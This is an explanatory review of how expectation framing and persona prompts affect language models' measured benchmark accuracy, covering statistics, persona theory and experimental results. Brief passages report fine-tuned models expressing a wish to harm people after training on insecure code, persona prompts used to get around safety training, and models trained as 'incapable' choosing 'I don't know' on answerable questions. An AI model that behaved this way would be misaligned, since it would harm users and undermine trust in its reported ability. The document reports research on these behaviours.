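# Expectation framing in prompts and its effect on measured model capability

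## What expectation framing is and how capability is measured

Expectation framing is wording in a prompt that describes a language model's ability or a task's difficulty without adding information needed to solve the task. A language model is a program that continues text, like the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, and a prompt is the text someone gives it. People who want better answers from these models are often advised to open with a line such as "you are an expert". People who test the models worry that a low score might come from how they worded the prompt. Psychologists have studied a similar question in people under the name of stereotype threat.

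Take a counting problem. In how many ways can eight people sit around a circular table if two of them refuse to sit side by side? An experimenter can put it to a model in at least four ways:

- the problem alone
- the problem after the sentence "You are an expert mathematician"
- the problem after "You are bad at mathematics"
- the problem after "This problem is very hard"

The answer is 3,600 each time (counting rotations as the same seating), and none of the added sentences helps anyone to find it. They can still affect a model's output, because the model uses the whole prompt to compute a probability for every possible next fragment of text, then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. A different opening sentence changes those probabilities, and a small change early on can lead to a different line of working. Only an experiment can show whether it also changes the share of right answers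 over a few hundred such problems.

Rewording a prompt can change a model's answers even when the new wording sets no expectation. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had four models answer factual and mathematical questions, each in seven wordings with the same meaning, five times per wording. On TruthfulQA, a question set that targets common misconceptions, two answers from Qwen3 8B to the same question differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording stayed the same and 17.2% of the time when it changed. So if one framed prompt scores two points below one neutral prompt, the cause may be the expectation or just the change in wording. The obvious remedy is to test several neutral and several framed versions.

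Added remarks can also lower scores. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) added material such as personas and emotional phrases to multiple-choice questions. The most harmful addition lowered accuracy by about 1.6 points in Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.8 points in GPT-5 with minimal reasoning (both models date from 2025), and by nearly 15 points in the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. These figures are the worst case from a mixed group that also included explanatory paraphrases, so they overstate the effect of a typical addition and do not isolate the effect of expectations.

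*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with framing closer to "you are bad at this". Four small open models (models whose parameters anyone can download) gave up on hard problems 21 to 34 points more often after a one-sentence statement that they were incapable than after a statement that they were capable. That is a large effect, though on giving up rather than accuracy. Because the experiment compares a negative sentence with a positive one, it doesn't show how much of the gap each caused. Separating their effects requires a neutral baseline, meaning the same task without any expectation framing.

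### Expectations and answer hints

The definition excludes wording that suggests an answer, such as "I think it's 5,040." Such wording also changes what a model does, but unlike "You are an expert," it gives the model an answer to adopt, so the result depends on whether that answer is right.

Hints of this kind can have large effects. In *Framing QA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) gave nine open models legal, financial and medical cases with four options each. The models chose correctly 55–62% of the time when the question was neutral and 70–90% when its wording favoured the right option. When the wording favoured a wrong option, accuracy was 48–62%, which was lower than the neutral score for seven models and a point or two higher for the other two.

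Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, found the same effect on about 42,000 short factual questions. (Sycophancy is a model's tendency to side with the user at the expense of the truth.) A user's stated opinion changed accuracy in all 14 models tested. The wording with the largest effect presented a wrong answer as something "we think", meaning the user and the model, and cut average accuracy from 57% to 28%. Seo and colleagues caution that "we" may turn the task into continuing a story in which the model has already agreed. They also varied remarks that don't suggest an answer, such as a claim of expertise or a request not to be let down. Varying these remarks changed accuracy by at most two points. These prompts all included a stated opinion, so they don't test expectation framing directly, but the difference in effect size is a good reason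 not to average hints and expectations together.

The line between expectation framing and clues about the task is a little blurry. A persona prompt, which instructs a model to answer as a certain kind of person, may reveal a question's field, for example by saying "you are an organic chemist". A difficulty label, which states that a task is easy, hard, unsolved or solvable, can also be a clue. On a multiple-choice test, "this is very hard" suggests that the obvious option is wrong. Both remarks count as expectation framing because neither contains information needed to solve the task, but an experimenter who finds an effect still has to ask whether the clue produced it.

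### How developers build and test language models

Developers build a language model in stages. In pre-training, they adjust billions of numerical parameters until the model predicts the next fragment of text well across an enormous collection of writing. The collection includes both textbook solutions and confused forum posts, and a model at this stage can continue either. In post-training, developers turn the model into an assistant by showing it examples of good replies and rewarding replies that people or automatic checks rate highly. They also train reasoning models to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering.

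Most chat systems accept two kinds of prompt. A system prompt, usually written by the company that deploys the model, sets standing instructions for the whole conversation, while a user prompt contains the request itself. An expectation can appear in either, and a result found with one may not hold for the other. System prompts can change how a model describes itself. Before doing any training, Wu and colleagues had ten open models choose among replies that expressed being capable, incapable, lovable, worthless and so on. In six of the ten, the most frequent choice changed with the system prompt.

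A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The score is usually accuracy, the share of tasks a model gets right, and benchmark reports tend to present it as a property of the model alone.

### Measured capability and the capability ceiling

Measured capability is the score a model gets on a task with a particular prompt, set of tools and compute budget. We can write this score as S(m, t, w, h, b), where m is the model, t the task, w the wording of the prompt, h the tools and b the budget. The score depends on all five, and the budget can affect it as much as anything written in the prompt.

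McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, showed this at the UK's AI Security Institute by giving six models much larger token budgets than usual. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. On FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens per attempt added 11.7 points on average. That gain was measured on 12 problems and varied greatly between models. On Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert knowledge in many fields, going from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added 11.9 points. The gain there was 15.5 points when the model received automatic feedback on whether each submitted answer was correct, and 8.3 when it did not. Scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, rose only 0.3 points.

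The capability ceiling is the best score the model could reach on a task under any prompt, tools and budget within a stated limit:

$$C(m,t) = \max_{(w,h,b)\,\in\,L} S(m,t,w,h,b)$$

Here L is the set of combinations that the limit allows. The limit is needed because a prompt could otherwise contain the solutions. For example, a tester might allow a Python interpreter, a million tokens per problem and any prompt that gives no task-specific help. The ceiling is then the highest score achievable under those rules.

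The ceiling is a maximum, so each measured score estimates a lower bound on it. McFadyen and colleagues describe their results as lower bounds because they deliberately used simple methods that they did not tailor to each benchmark. A high score shows that the ceiling is at least about that high, but a low score shows much less, because another prompt or a larger budget might have produced a higher score.

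Telling a model that it is bad at mathematics may lower its measured capability, but it cannot lower the ceiling as long as the limit also allows the neutral prompt. If adding a sentence to the prompt raises the score, then the neutral score was an underestimate, and the ceiling is unchanged.

Wu and colleagues give an example of a score falling without a loss of knowledge. They fine-tuned some models (gave them a small amount of extra training) on everyday reactions written from the perspective of someone who believes they are incapable, and others on reactions from someone who believes they are capable. The two versions answered about the same number of questions correctly on a multiple-choice test. The researchers then added "I don't know" as an option. On questions that both versions had answered correctly without it, the "incapable" version chose it 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as the "capable"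 one. Training caused this difference, not a prompt, but a tester who saw only the results with the extra option could easily have mistaken abstention for ignorance.

Faghih and colleagues offer one way to bound how far an ordinary score might lie below the ceiling. For each question, they estimate the share of equivalent wordings that a model answers correctly. Because the benchmark's own wording is in the set, ordinary accuracy must lie between the share of questions the model solves under every wording and the share it solves under at least one. For the median model, the gap between those two shares was 20–24 points on two mathematics benchmarks and a tool-use benchmark, and 37 points on MMLU, a broad collection of multiple-choice exam questions. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) draws the same distinction and uses the term "latent capability" for success under at least one wording.

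Counting success under at least one wording still overestimates the ceiling. It lets the tester pick a different wording for each question after seeing which one worked, and there may be no single prompt that achieves that score across the whole benchmark. Luck also inflates the score, since a program that guesses at random among four options has a 76% chance of being right at least once in five tries. For this reason, the upper figure for MMLU is more suspect than the figures for mathematics, where a random guess is rarely right.

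### How precise a score is

Chance also enters every ordinary score. The questions in a benchmark are a sample of those its designers might have chosen, and another sample would have been a bit easier or harder for the model. The standard error is the typical size of this chance variation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for questions that are simply right or wrong. If a model answers a share p of n independent questions correctly, then

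$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 198 questions and 60% accuracy, p(1−p) is 0.24. Dividing by 198 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.0348, or about 3.5 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, from roughly 53% to 67%. This range is wide for a benchmark of respectable size, and many of the effects people attribute to a sentence in a prompt would fit inside it.

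An experimenter can compare two prompts more precisely by giving the model the same questions under both and comparing the results question by question. If the two scores were independent and near 60%, both would vary, and the standard error of their difference would be about 4.9 points, so the difference would have to reach nearly 10 points to stand out from chance. Using the same questions reduces this error because most of the variation in a score comes from differences in question difficulty. A hard question tends to be hard under either prompt, so this variation largely cancels in the difference.

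Suppose a model answers 119 of 198 questions correctly with the neutral prompt. When "you are bad at mathematics" is added, it gets 16 of those questions wrong and 4 others right, so its score falls to 107, a drop of 6.1 percentage points. If the two scores are treated as independent, the standard error of their difference is 5.0 points, and the drop could easily be chance. Comparing the answers question by question, with the 178 unchanged results counted as zeros, reduces the standard error to 2.2 points. The drop is then 2.7 standard errors, which is hard to attribute to chance.

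Repeating each question helps further, because a model usually generates text partly at random and may get a problem right once and wrong the next time. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculated the combined benefit for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Two typical models near 50% accuracy must differ by 11 percentage points for the difference to be significant at the conventional 5% level. Comparing them problem by problem lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4. Wang expects an even larger reduction when the two things compared are very similar, as one model under two prompts should be.

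Repeated answers to a question don't count as extra questions, though. Asking 198 questions ten times gives 1,980 answers, but putting n = 1,980 into the formula would give a standard error of 1.1 points, which is far too small for conclusions about questions of that kind in general. Miller illustrates the same mistake with MGSM, a benchmark that repeats 250 school mathematics problems in several languages to make 2,500 questions. Treating them all as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 points, while grouping the translations of each problem gave 1.62.

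## Why a statement about ability can change a model's output

Telling a model "you are bad at mathematics" might lower its score, and the usual explanation starts with pre-training. The model learns to continue text written by people of very different ability, and its predictions are more accurate if they depend on who seems to be writing.

Suppose the seating problem from the previous section appears on two web pages. One is from a combinatorics textbook, where the next lines almost always lead to 3,600. The other is from a homework forum, where the writer has already confused rows with circles, so a wrong total is quite likely. A model that gave both pages the same continuation would predict at least one of them badly, so pre-training favours parameters that respond to clues about the writer, such as notation, vocabulary and earlier mistakes, without anyone having to label the pages by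 skill.

A prompt contains clues about the writer's skill, which shift the model's probabilities towards what a writer of that sort would put next. Each piece of text the model adds becomes a further clue. The model "infers" the writer's skill only in the sense that its predictions vary with the evidence about skill, roughly as they would if it had estimated that skill.

Skill is one of many things a model could infer this way. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the characteristics that persist across one speaker's documents, such as traits, values and style. Because these characteristics persist, a model that has inferred them can more easily predict the rest of that speaker's text.

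The inference can cover many possible people at once. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, described a dialogue system as role-playing a distribution of characters that narrows as the conversation goes on. They illustrated this with twenty questions. A model that has supposedly "thought of" an object will name one when the player gives up, but if the player regenerates that reply, the model may name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers. Their account was mainly about models before post-training.

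### The mixture formula

If the model spreads its bets over writers of different skill, its chance of being right is an average over those writers:

$$P(\text{correct}\mid \text{question, framing})=\sum_{s}P(\text{correct}\mid \text{question}, s)\,P(s\mid \text{question, framing})$$

Here s is a skill level. The first factor is the chance of a right answer when the model continues text by a writer with that skill. The second is the weight the model gives to that skill level after processing the prompt.

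In a hypothetical case with two kinds of writer, a model answers correctly with probability 0.9 when it continues a skilled writer's text and 0.4 when it continues an unskilled writer's text. If a neutral prompt puts a weight of 0.8 on the skilled writer, the model's accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80. A framing that raises that weight to 0.9 increases accuracy to 0.85, while one that lowers it to 0.3 reduces accuracy to 0.55.

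The positive framing gains 5 points and the negative one loses 25. Part of this difference arises because the numbers chosen make the negative framing stronger evidence. The starting weight of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. Raising it to 0.9, or 9 to 1, takes a sentence that is 2.25 times as common in skilled writers' text as in unskilled writers' text. Lowering it to 0.3 takes one that is about 9.3 times as common in unskilled writers' text. A positive sentence of equal strength would raise the weight to 0.97 and accuracy to about 0.89, a gain of 9 points compared with the loss of 25.

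The rest of the difference comes from the starting point. A model that puts a weight of 0.8 on the skilled writer can gain at most 10 points, if the weight rises to 1, and can lose up to 40, if it falls to 0. With a starting weight of 0.2, encouragement can add up to 40 points and discouragement can remove at most 10.

Framing should have its largest effect on questions that skilled writers would get right and unskilled writers would get wrong. If both groups would get a question right, or both would get it wrong, changing how much weight the model gives each group won't affect its accuracy.

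The 0.9 in the example is also a limit on the model, and a real expert might score higher. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) compare a model to an author writing a character. If a character states that water boils at 50°C, the author may have intended the mistake or may not know the correct boiling point. A framing can remove intended mistakes, but describing the character as brilliant cannot supply knowledge that the author lacks.

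The formula assumes that framing affects the answer only by changing the weights. Zhang, You and colleagues (2026), in *R²A*, make the same assumption in a more general version, where z is a whole character and not just a skill level. Let q₀ be the weights on task x without a persona prompt, q_A the weights with one, and U(x, z) the expected score when the model continues as character z. The persona prompt then changes the score by

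$$\Delta(x)=\int \left[q_A(z\mid x)-q_0(z\mid x)\right]U(x,z)\,dz$$

When models were given the same description of a responsible professional on many tasks, their scores rose on some, barely changed on others and fell on several. The equation allows for all three outcomes, because a character that suits one task may not suit another. For instance, a habit of asking for missing information helps only when information is missing. But nobody can observe z directly in these models, so almost any pattern of results would fit the equation. Testing it requires controlling the evidence about skill or finding a model in which skill can be measured.

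### Tests on models that only continue text

OpenAI ran an early test of the first kind on Codex, a model fine-tuned on public code. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) describes how the researchers put three other problems with solutions before each of 158 HumanEval problems. The three solutions were either all correct or all subtly wrong, with errors such as a loop that ends one step early. A third version of the prompt had no examples. The examples never included the problem being tested, so the model could not simply copy a wrong answer.

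Codex wrote worse code after the faulty examples than after the correct ones, and the gap grew with model size. Adding the comment "write correct code even if the previous code contains bugs" to some prompts helped only a little. The paper reports these effects in charts, without exact figures in the text.

*Inverse Scaling* (2023) points out that larger models still wrote more correct code overall. However, their code was worse after faulty examples than after clean ones by a wider margin than smaller models' code was. One would expect this if larger models are better at recognizing the quality of a text and matching it. The OpenAI researchers thought it unlikely that much of the drop came from faulty code being unusual input, because public code contains many errors of this sort.

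A bug in the prompt can also lower a model's score without the model inferring anything about skill. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) put a potential bug in the half-finished solution that the model had to complete. On a version of HumanEval, the share of problems solved at the first attempt fell from 41–55%, depending on the model, to 0.5–3.1%. In about 90% of the failures, the models' usual completions were the same as without the bug. These models failed because they did not react to the bug, unlike Codex, whose score fell because it reacted to the faulty examples.

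Every chess player in the data has a rating, so researchers can test whether a model trained on chess games contains an internal estimate of the players' skill. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two small language models, with 25 and 50 million parameters, to predict the next character in the written moves of 16 million online games. The models did not see the players' ratings. Karvonen then trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a network's activations (the numbers it computes internally) as input. Using the larger model's activations, the probe classified players as rated below 1550 or above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached 69.3% on an untrained network.

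A probe shows that the information is present, but not whether the model uses it. To test this, Karvonen computed a "skill vector" by averaging the model's activations over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracting the average over 2,000 games by weak players. Adding this vector to the model's activations should make it play as if the players were stronger, and subtracting it should do the opposite. The table gives the percentage of games won against the lowest level of the chess program Stockfish, over 5,000 games in each condition.

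| Model and starting position | Unchanged | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million parameters, normal start | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| 50 million parameters, after 20 random moves | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |
| 25 million parameters, normal start | 49.6 | 54.8 | 5.5 |
| 25 million parameters, after 20 random moves | 15.7 | 31.3 | 3.6 |

In games with a normal start, adding the skill vector raised the larger model's win rate by less than 3 points, while subtracting it lowered the rate by almost 58. Karvonen suggests that the model had little room to improve because the average rating in its training games, 1690, was already above its own ability. Games that start with twenty random moves look like the work of very weak players. The model played far below its ability in these games, and adding the skill vector multiplied its win rate by 2.6.

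This is the closest match to the mixture formula that anyone has found in a working model. However, subtracting a vector might simply damage the network. Karvonen checked that over 98% of its moves remained legal, but a damaged network could probably still find legal moves more easily than good ones. The experiment shows that a model can contain an adjustable estimate of skill, but because it changed the activations directly, it doesn't show that a sentence in a prompt would adjust that estimate.

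Work on labelled training text comes closer to that. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on web documents, each preceded by the address of its source website. They left the addresses out for the last 10% of training so that the model would also work without them. At test time they could put an address in front of a question, much as a user might add "you are an expert".

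On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, this model scored 54.7% with no address. It scored 60.9% with the address of Fact Monster, a trivia site, and 53.6% with that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive content. The test used 1,000 questions, so the 1.1-point drop could easily be chance, but the 6.2-point rise is hard to explain that way. The gain is larger than the loss, as the formula predicts for a model that doesn't assume a skilled writer by default. On a set of easy science questions, however, the loss was larger, with Fact Monster's address raising the score by 1.1 points and 4chan's lowering it by 2.9.

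The same labels barely helped a model with standard training. When Gao and colleagues put a fitting web address before each of ten benchmarks, that model's average score went from 55.7% to 55.8%, while the score of the model trained with addresses rose from 56.7% to 57.2%. They also found that random strings worked as well as real addresses during training, as long as each website kept its own string. A label's effect apparently comes from the documents it appeared with. This could be a problem for expectation framing, because proofs by expert mathematicians rarely state that the author is an expert.

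### A model's own earlier mistakes

In a long conversation, much of the evidence about skill comes from the model's own replies. The two-writer example shows how quickly this evidence could add up. If the skilled writer starts with a weight of 0.8, a right first answer raises that weight to 0.9 and expected accuracy on the next question to 0.85, because a right answer is 2.25 times as likely from the skilled writer (0.9 against 0.4). A wrong first answer lowers the weight to 0.4 and expected accuracy to 0.60, and a second wrong answer lowers them to 0.1 and 0.45.

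Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested for such an effect in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a simple task. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers then replaced the model's earlier replies with their own, controlling the share of wrong totals, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model had added the right number to the previous total, even when that total was wrong.

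Accuracy at turn 100 fell steadily as the share of earlier mistakes rose. Larger models handled long conversations better, and those with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect when the history contained no mistakes, but they also got worse as the researchers added mistakes. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning and describe it as a drift "toward a personality that makes errors". Asking the models to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem, but removing the earlier turns reduced it.

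The effect disappeared in the reasoning versions of Qwen3, a family of open models. Their accuracy stayed level even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers offer two possible reasons. Training that rewards correct results may weaken a model's tendency to match the text that came before. Or the models may start fresh at each turn, since the software removes their earlier reasoning from the conversation and their new reasoning did not refer back to previous answers. The experiment doesn't separate the two, so it is unclear whether these models would also resist a statement that they are incompetent. They should if they have lost the tendency to match the text around them, but they might not if they only ignore their old answers, because the statement is still in the prompt.

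Mistakes in the conversation still affect later models. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, put wrong answers into the context of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that performance fell by 38% in mathematics and 40% in coding. However, the wrong answers were to the same question the model then had to solve, so a model could do badly just by repeating them. Models often carry errors forward in this way. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) examined conversations in which a model failed a task that it could usually solve when given all the information at once. In 70–90% of cases, the failure traced back to a wrong or misleading reply the model had given earlier. Neither result is good evidence that models match an inferred skill level, because even a perfectly confident model could make the same errors by building on a bad answer.

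Training can reduce this dependence. When Nam and colleagues included artificial mistakes in the training conversations, models did 43–60% better in misleading contexts than models given the same kind of training without the mistakes.

### How post-training sets the default

Most people use post-trained models, and what matters in these models is how much weight they give to skilled writers before any framing. Marks and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic argue that post-training raises this weight. Developers present each conversation to the model as a dialogue between a user and a character called the Assistant, whose lines the model writes. On this view, rewarding good replies refines the model's picture of the Assistant, so that the character comes to resemble a knowledgeable and careful person.

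In the formula, the default weight on skilled writers moves towards 1, so adding "you are an expert" can raise it only a little. Post-training on mathematics and code may also raise the other factor, the chance of a right answer when the model continues as a skilled writer. That would improve scores without changing the character the model adopts.

Marks and colleagues support their view with experiments on fine-tuning. Models that learned to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests later expressed, in unrelated conversations, a wish to harm people. This did not happen when the training prompts explicitly asked for the same insecure code. The difference makes sense if the model treats each training example as evidence about the sort of character who would write it. Someone who secretly inserts a security flaw is probably malicious, unlike someone who is just following instructions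 to include one.

Measuring activations shows the default character more directly. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer 240 questions in each. They averaged the activations over the in-character replies for each role, which gave the role a position in a space with thousands of dimensions. They looked for the directions along which the roles differed most. In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical or theatrical roles, such as the bard, to professional ones, such as the reviewer and the consultant. The models' normal behaviour lay 3% of the way in from the professional end of this direction, and somewhere in the middle of the other main directions.

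The researchers defined the assistant axis as the difference between a model's average activations for normal behaviour and its average activations for all the roles. Moving a model's activations along this axis changed its behaviour. When Qwen 3 32B was given the prompt "You are a debugger" and asked its name, it normally answered that it was Qwen. After the researchers pushed its activations away from the Assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. In the unmodified model, the prompt had given the Assistant a job without replacing its default character. If other expert prompts work the same way, one would expect them to have small effects on accuracy.

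A model's default character can shift during a conversation. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, models stayed near the Assistant end while they helped with code or writing, but drifted away when users discussed emotional problems or questioned the model about its own nature. The user's latest message explained 53–77% of the variation in the model's position, but it poorly predicted the change from the previous turn. A remark about ability might therefore take effect immediately and fade when the subject changes, although nobody has tested this.

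Lu and colleagues also tried preventing drift by stopping the activations from falling below a typical level on the axis. This cut harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts that used a persona to get around safety training, without lowering scores on four benchmarks that included mathematics and general knowledge. Scores rose slightly with some settings, which is consistent with the models' default already being close to the best they can do on such tests.

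But the axis measures how much a model resembles its usual Assistant, not its skill. The "fool" role is among the furthest from the Assistant in two of the three models, but so are the zealot and the narcissist, which don't necessarily imply low skill. The "amateur" stands out mainly on the second direction, where the Assistant is in the middle. The study did not measure how accuracy on hard problems changes as a model moves along the axis, which would connect the axis to the mixture formula.

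### Predictions and gaps

For a model with thorough post-training, this account predicts that positive framing will help little and negative framing can do more harm. It also predicts that samples of work will influence the output more than statements about ability, because three faulty programs are stronger evidence of a writer's skill than a claim of expertise, which anyone can make. The Codex result fits this prediction, since a plain instruction to write correct code undid only a little of the damage from the faulty examples.

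A drop in accuracy after "you are bad at mathematics" would not by itself confirm the account, because post-training also teaches models to follow instructions. A model may treat the sentence as a request to play someone who is bad at mathematics, and so make errors it could otherwise avoid. One test would be to give evidence of low skill that doesn't read as a request, such as a few weak solutions to other problems, and see whether accuracy still falls.

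Other errors seem unrelated to the assumed writer. Models have stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9 while solving much harder problems, a pattern that isn't typical of people at any skill level. Marks and colleagues attribute such cases to the limits of the underlying model, and they are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour its character explains. Rewording a question without hinting at ability can also change the answer, as the experiments in the previous section showed.

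The formula also leaves out effort. It gives the chance that an answer is correct, but a model that expects to fail may write a shorter solution, choose "I don't know" or stop early. The "incapable" models of Wu and colleagues chose "I don't know" on questions they could answer. One could widen s to include persistence as well as skill, since people who doubt their ability often give up sooner. But each trait added to s makes the formula easier to fit to any result. To predict when a model will stop, the formula would need a separate measurement of persistence, comparable to Karvonen's probe for chess skill.

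## Telling a model that it is an expert

The advice to open a prompt with "you are an expert" became popular in 2023, when several papers reported large gains from expert roles. Most of the prompts behind those gains also included other help, such as instructions for the task or part of the answer.

*ExpertPrompting* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) had GPT-3.5 write a detailed description of the ideal expert for each request, then answer the request with that description in the prompt. GPT-4 compared 500 of these answers with ordinary ones, and preferred the expert answer 48.5% of the time and the ordinary one 23% of the time.

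For the request "Describe the structure of an atom", the description introduced a physicist who could explain the protons and neutrons in the nucleus, the electrons in shells around it, and the electromagnetic and nuclear forces. The resulting answer covered electromagnetic and strong nuclear forces, which the ordinary answer left out. GPT-3.5 had written the description itself, so it added no outside knowledge, but it served as an outline for the answer. A fixed sentence telling the model to imagine being an expert seems to have done much less. It changed the average length of answers by less than a word, while the tailored descriptions added about 30 words.

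In *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting*, Kong, Zhao and colleagues (2023) measured accuracy instead of preference. They gave ChatGPT a role, added a reply in which it accepted the role, and then asked the question. Accuracy rose on 10 of 12 benchmarks. The largest gain, from 23.8% to 84.2%, was on a task that involved joining the last letters of several words. The prompt for this task cast the model as a teacher showing students how to do it. The model tended to answer at once without the role, but went through the words one by one with it. The instruction "Let's think step by step", which contains no claim of expertise, also raised accuracy on this task, to 53.2%.

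On AQuA, a set of 254 multiple-choice algebra problems, Kong and colleagues built up the prompt in stages, which makes it possible to see how much the bare role contributed:

| Prompt | Accuracy on AQuA (%) |
|---|---|
| Question alone | 53.5 |
| "You are a math teacher" | 57.1 |
| An excellent teacher who always teaches correctly, with the user as a student | 60.2 |
| The same, plus a reply accepting the role | 61.4 |
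| The same, with a more enthusiastic reply | 63.8 |

The role alone added 3.6 points, or nine questions, which is about a third of the total gain and small enough to be chance. The choice of expert made little difference. With the full two-part prompt, the model scored 60.2% as a mathematician and 59.8% as either a police officer or a farmer, a difference of one question.

In *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases*, Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues (2023) found that models did better when they impersonated an expert in the question's field than when they impersonated an expert in another field. This comparison has no neutral baseline, so it doesn't show that telling a model it is an expert works better than giving it no role.

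### Bare roles

A bare claim such as "you are a mathematician" is expectation framing. If the persona also includes an instruction to check every step, any gain may come from that instruction.

Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, tested prompts that only named a role, such as "You are a lawyer" or "You are talking to a lawyer". They tried 162 roles, including 112 occupations, on 2,410 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, using open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. No role significantly improved accuracy over asking the question alone. Most made no significant difference, and some lowered accuracy.

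Matching the role to the subject helped very little. Scores were 0.4 percentage points higher with roles from the question's own field, such as a lawyer for a law question, than with roles from other fields. The study used over two thousand questions and 162 roles, enough to distinguish this difference from chance, but the difference is too small to matter to most users.

Zheng and colleagues also found that picking the best role for each question after seeing the results raises accuracy a lot, but with 162 roles tried per question, luck could explain much of the rise. They then tried to predict the best role in advance, for example by training a classifier on part of the data. Most of their methods did only slightly better than choosing a role at random, and for the Qwen model they did worse. If matching experts to questions had a real benefit, the best role should have been easier to predict.

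*Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2024) compared 162 personas of many kinds with 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant". Results varied more across the personas than across the paraphrases in all seven models and on all five datasets. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) found that expert personas often helped or made no difference, but occasionally did harm. Irrelevant details in a persona, such as a name or a colour, often lowered scores, even in the largest models tested.

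Papers still report big gains. In *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on seven benchmarks and found improvements of up to 44 percentage points. Their main prompt told the model that it was an expert in some role and asked it to think step by step. They reported only the best combination of role and position in the prompt for each model and benchmark, which would inflate the score even if no role had any effect.

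The 44-point gain was for Gemma 3 12B on AQuA, which scored 23.2% with "think step by step" and 67.3% with the best expert prompt. Random guessing among AQuA's five options gives 20%. Gemma 2 9B, an older and smaller model, scored 52–55% on the same problems without an expert role, so it's hard to believe that Gemma 3 could barely beat guessing. Khan and colleagues used a program that searched each response for the first text that looked like an answer. It may have misread many of Gemma 3's baseline responses, in which case the expert prompt mainly made the answers readable to the program.

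Their test of the word "expert" is more informative. They took the best prompt for each of six models on three benchmarks and removed that word. Scores fell in 15 of the 18 cases, and the median change across all 18 was a drop of about 1.8%. Even this probably overstates the word's effect. The researchers had picked each original prompt because it scored highest, so part of its advantage was likely luck, and almost any changed version would probably score a little lower.

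### Recalled knowledge and learned style

By 2026, studies of expert personas had reported both large gains and null results. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, proposed that the effect depends on when a model acquired the ability a task requires. On their account, personas damage abilities learned in pre-training, such as recalling facts, and improve those learned in post-training, such as following a format or adopting a tone.

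They tested six open models. Three were ordinary assistants with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and one was Mixtral 8x7B, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. The other two were reasoning-distilled models, which are small models trained on the written reasoning of a larger one, here DeepSeek-R1. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 12 personas from the ExpertPrompting template. Eight were experts in fields such as mathematics, coding and the humanities, and four were defined by how they work: a critic, a safety monitor, a helpful assistant and a compliant one. Each persona had versions of roughly 5, 75 and 150 tokens.

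On MMLU, accuracy was 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with the shortest persona and 66.3% with the longest. The baseline matches Qwen2.5-7B's, so these figures seem to describe that model alone and not an average of six. MMLU has 14,042 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 0.4 points, which is too small for chance to explain the drop.

The researchers measured the quality of longer answers with MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part requests in eight categories. Another model graded each answer from 1 to 10. With the long expert persona, scores rose by 0.65 for extracting information from a text, 0.60 for science and engineering, and 0.40 for reasoning. Scores also rose for writing and role-play, but fell by 0.65 for coding, 0.20 for the humanities, and 0.10 for mathematics.

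Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona puts the model into an instruction-following mode, which interferes with recall. Their example asks for the chance of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice. Without a persona, Mistral 7B correctly answered 35/36, because only one of the 36 outcomes gives a lower total. With a mathematician persona, it counted nine such outcomes.

The long personas also contained working instructions. The mathematician was to double-check every operation and watch for sign errors, and the programmer was to test code mentally against unusual inputs. The extraction specialist was to reformat information into "clean, structured outputs" and never make anything up, which is close to what the grader would reward. A gain in extraction is therefore weak evidence that claimed expertise helps. The shortest personas are a cleaner test because they contained little beyond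 a label, such as "You are a mathematician." MMLU scores were 3.6 points lower with the label alone, and a further 1.7 points lower with the longer text.

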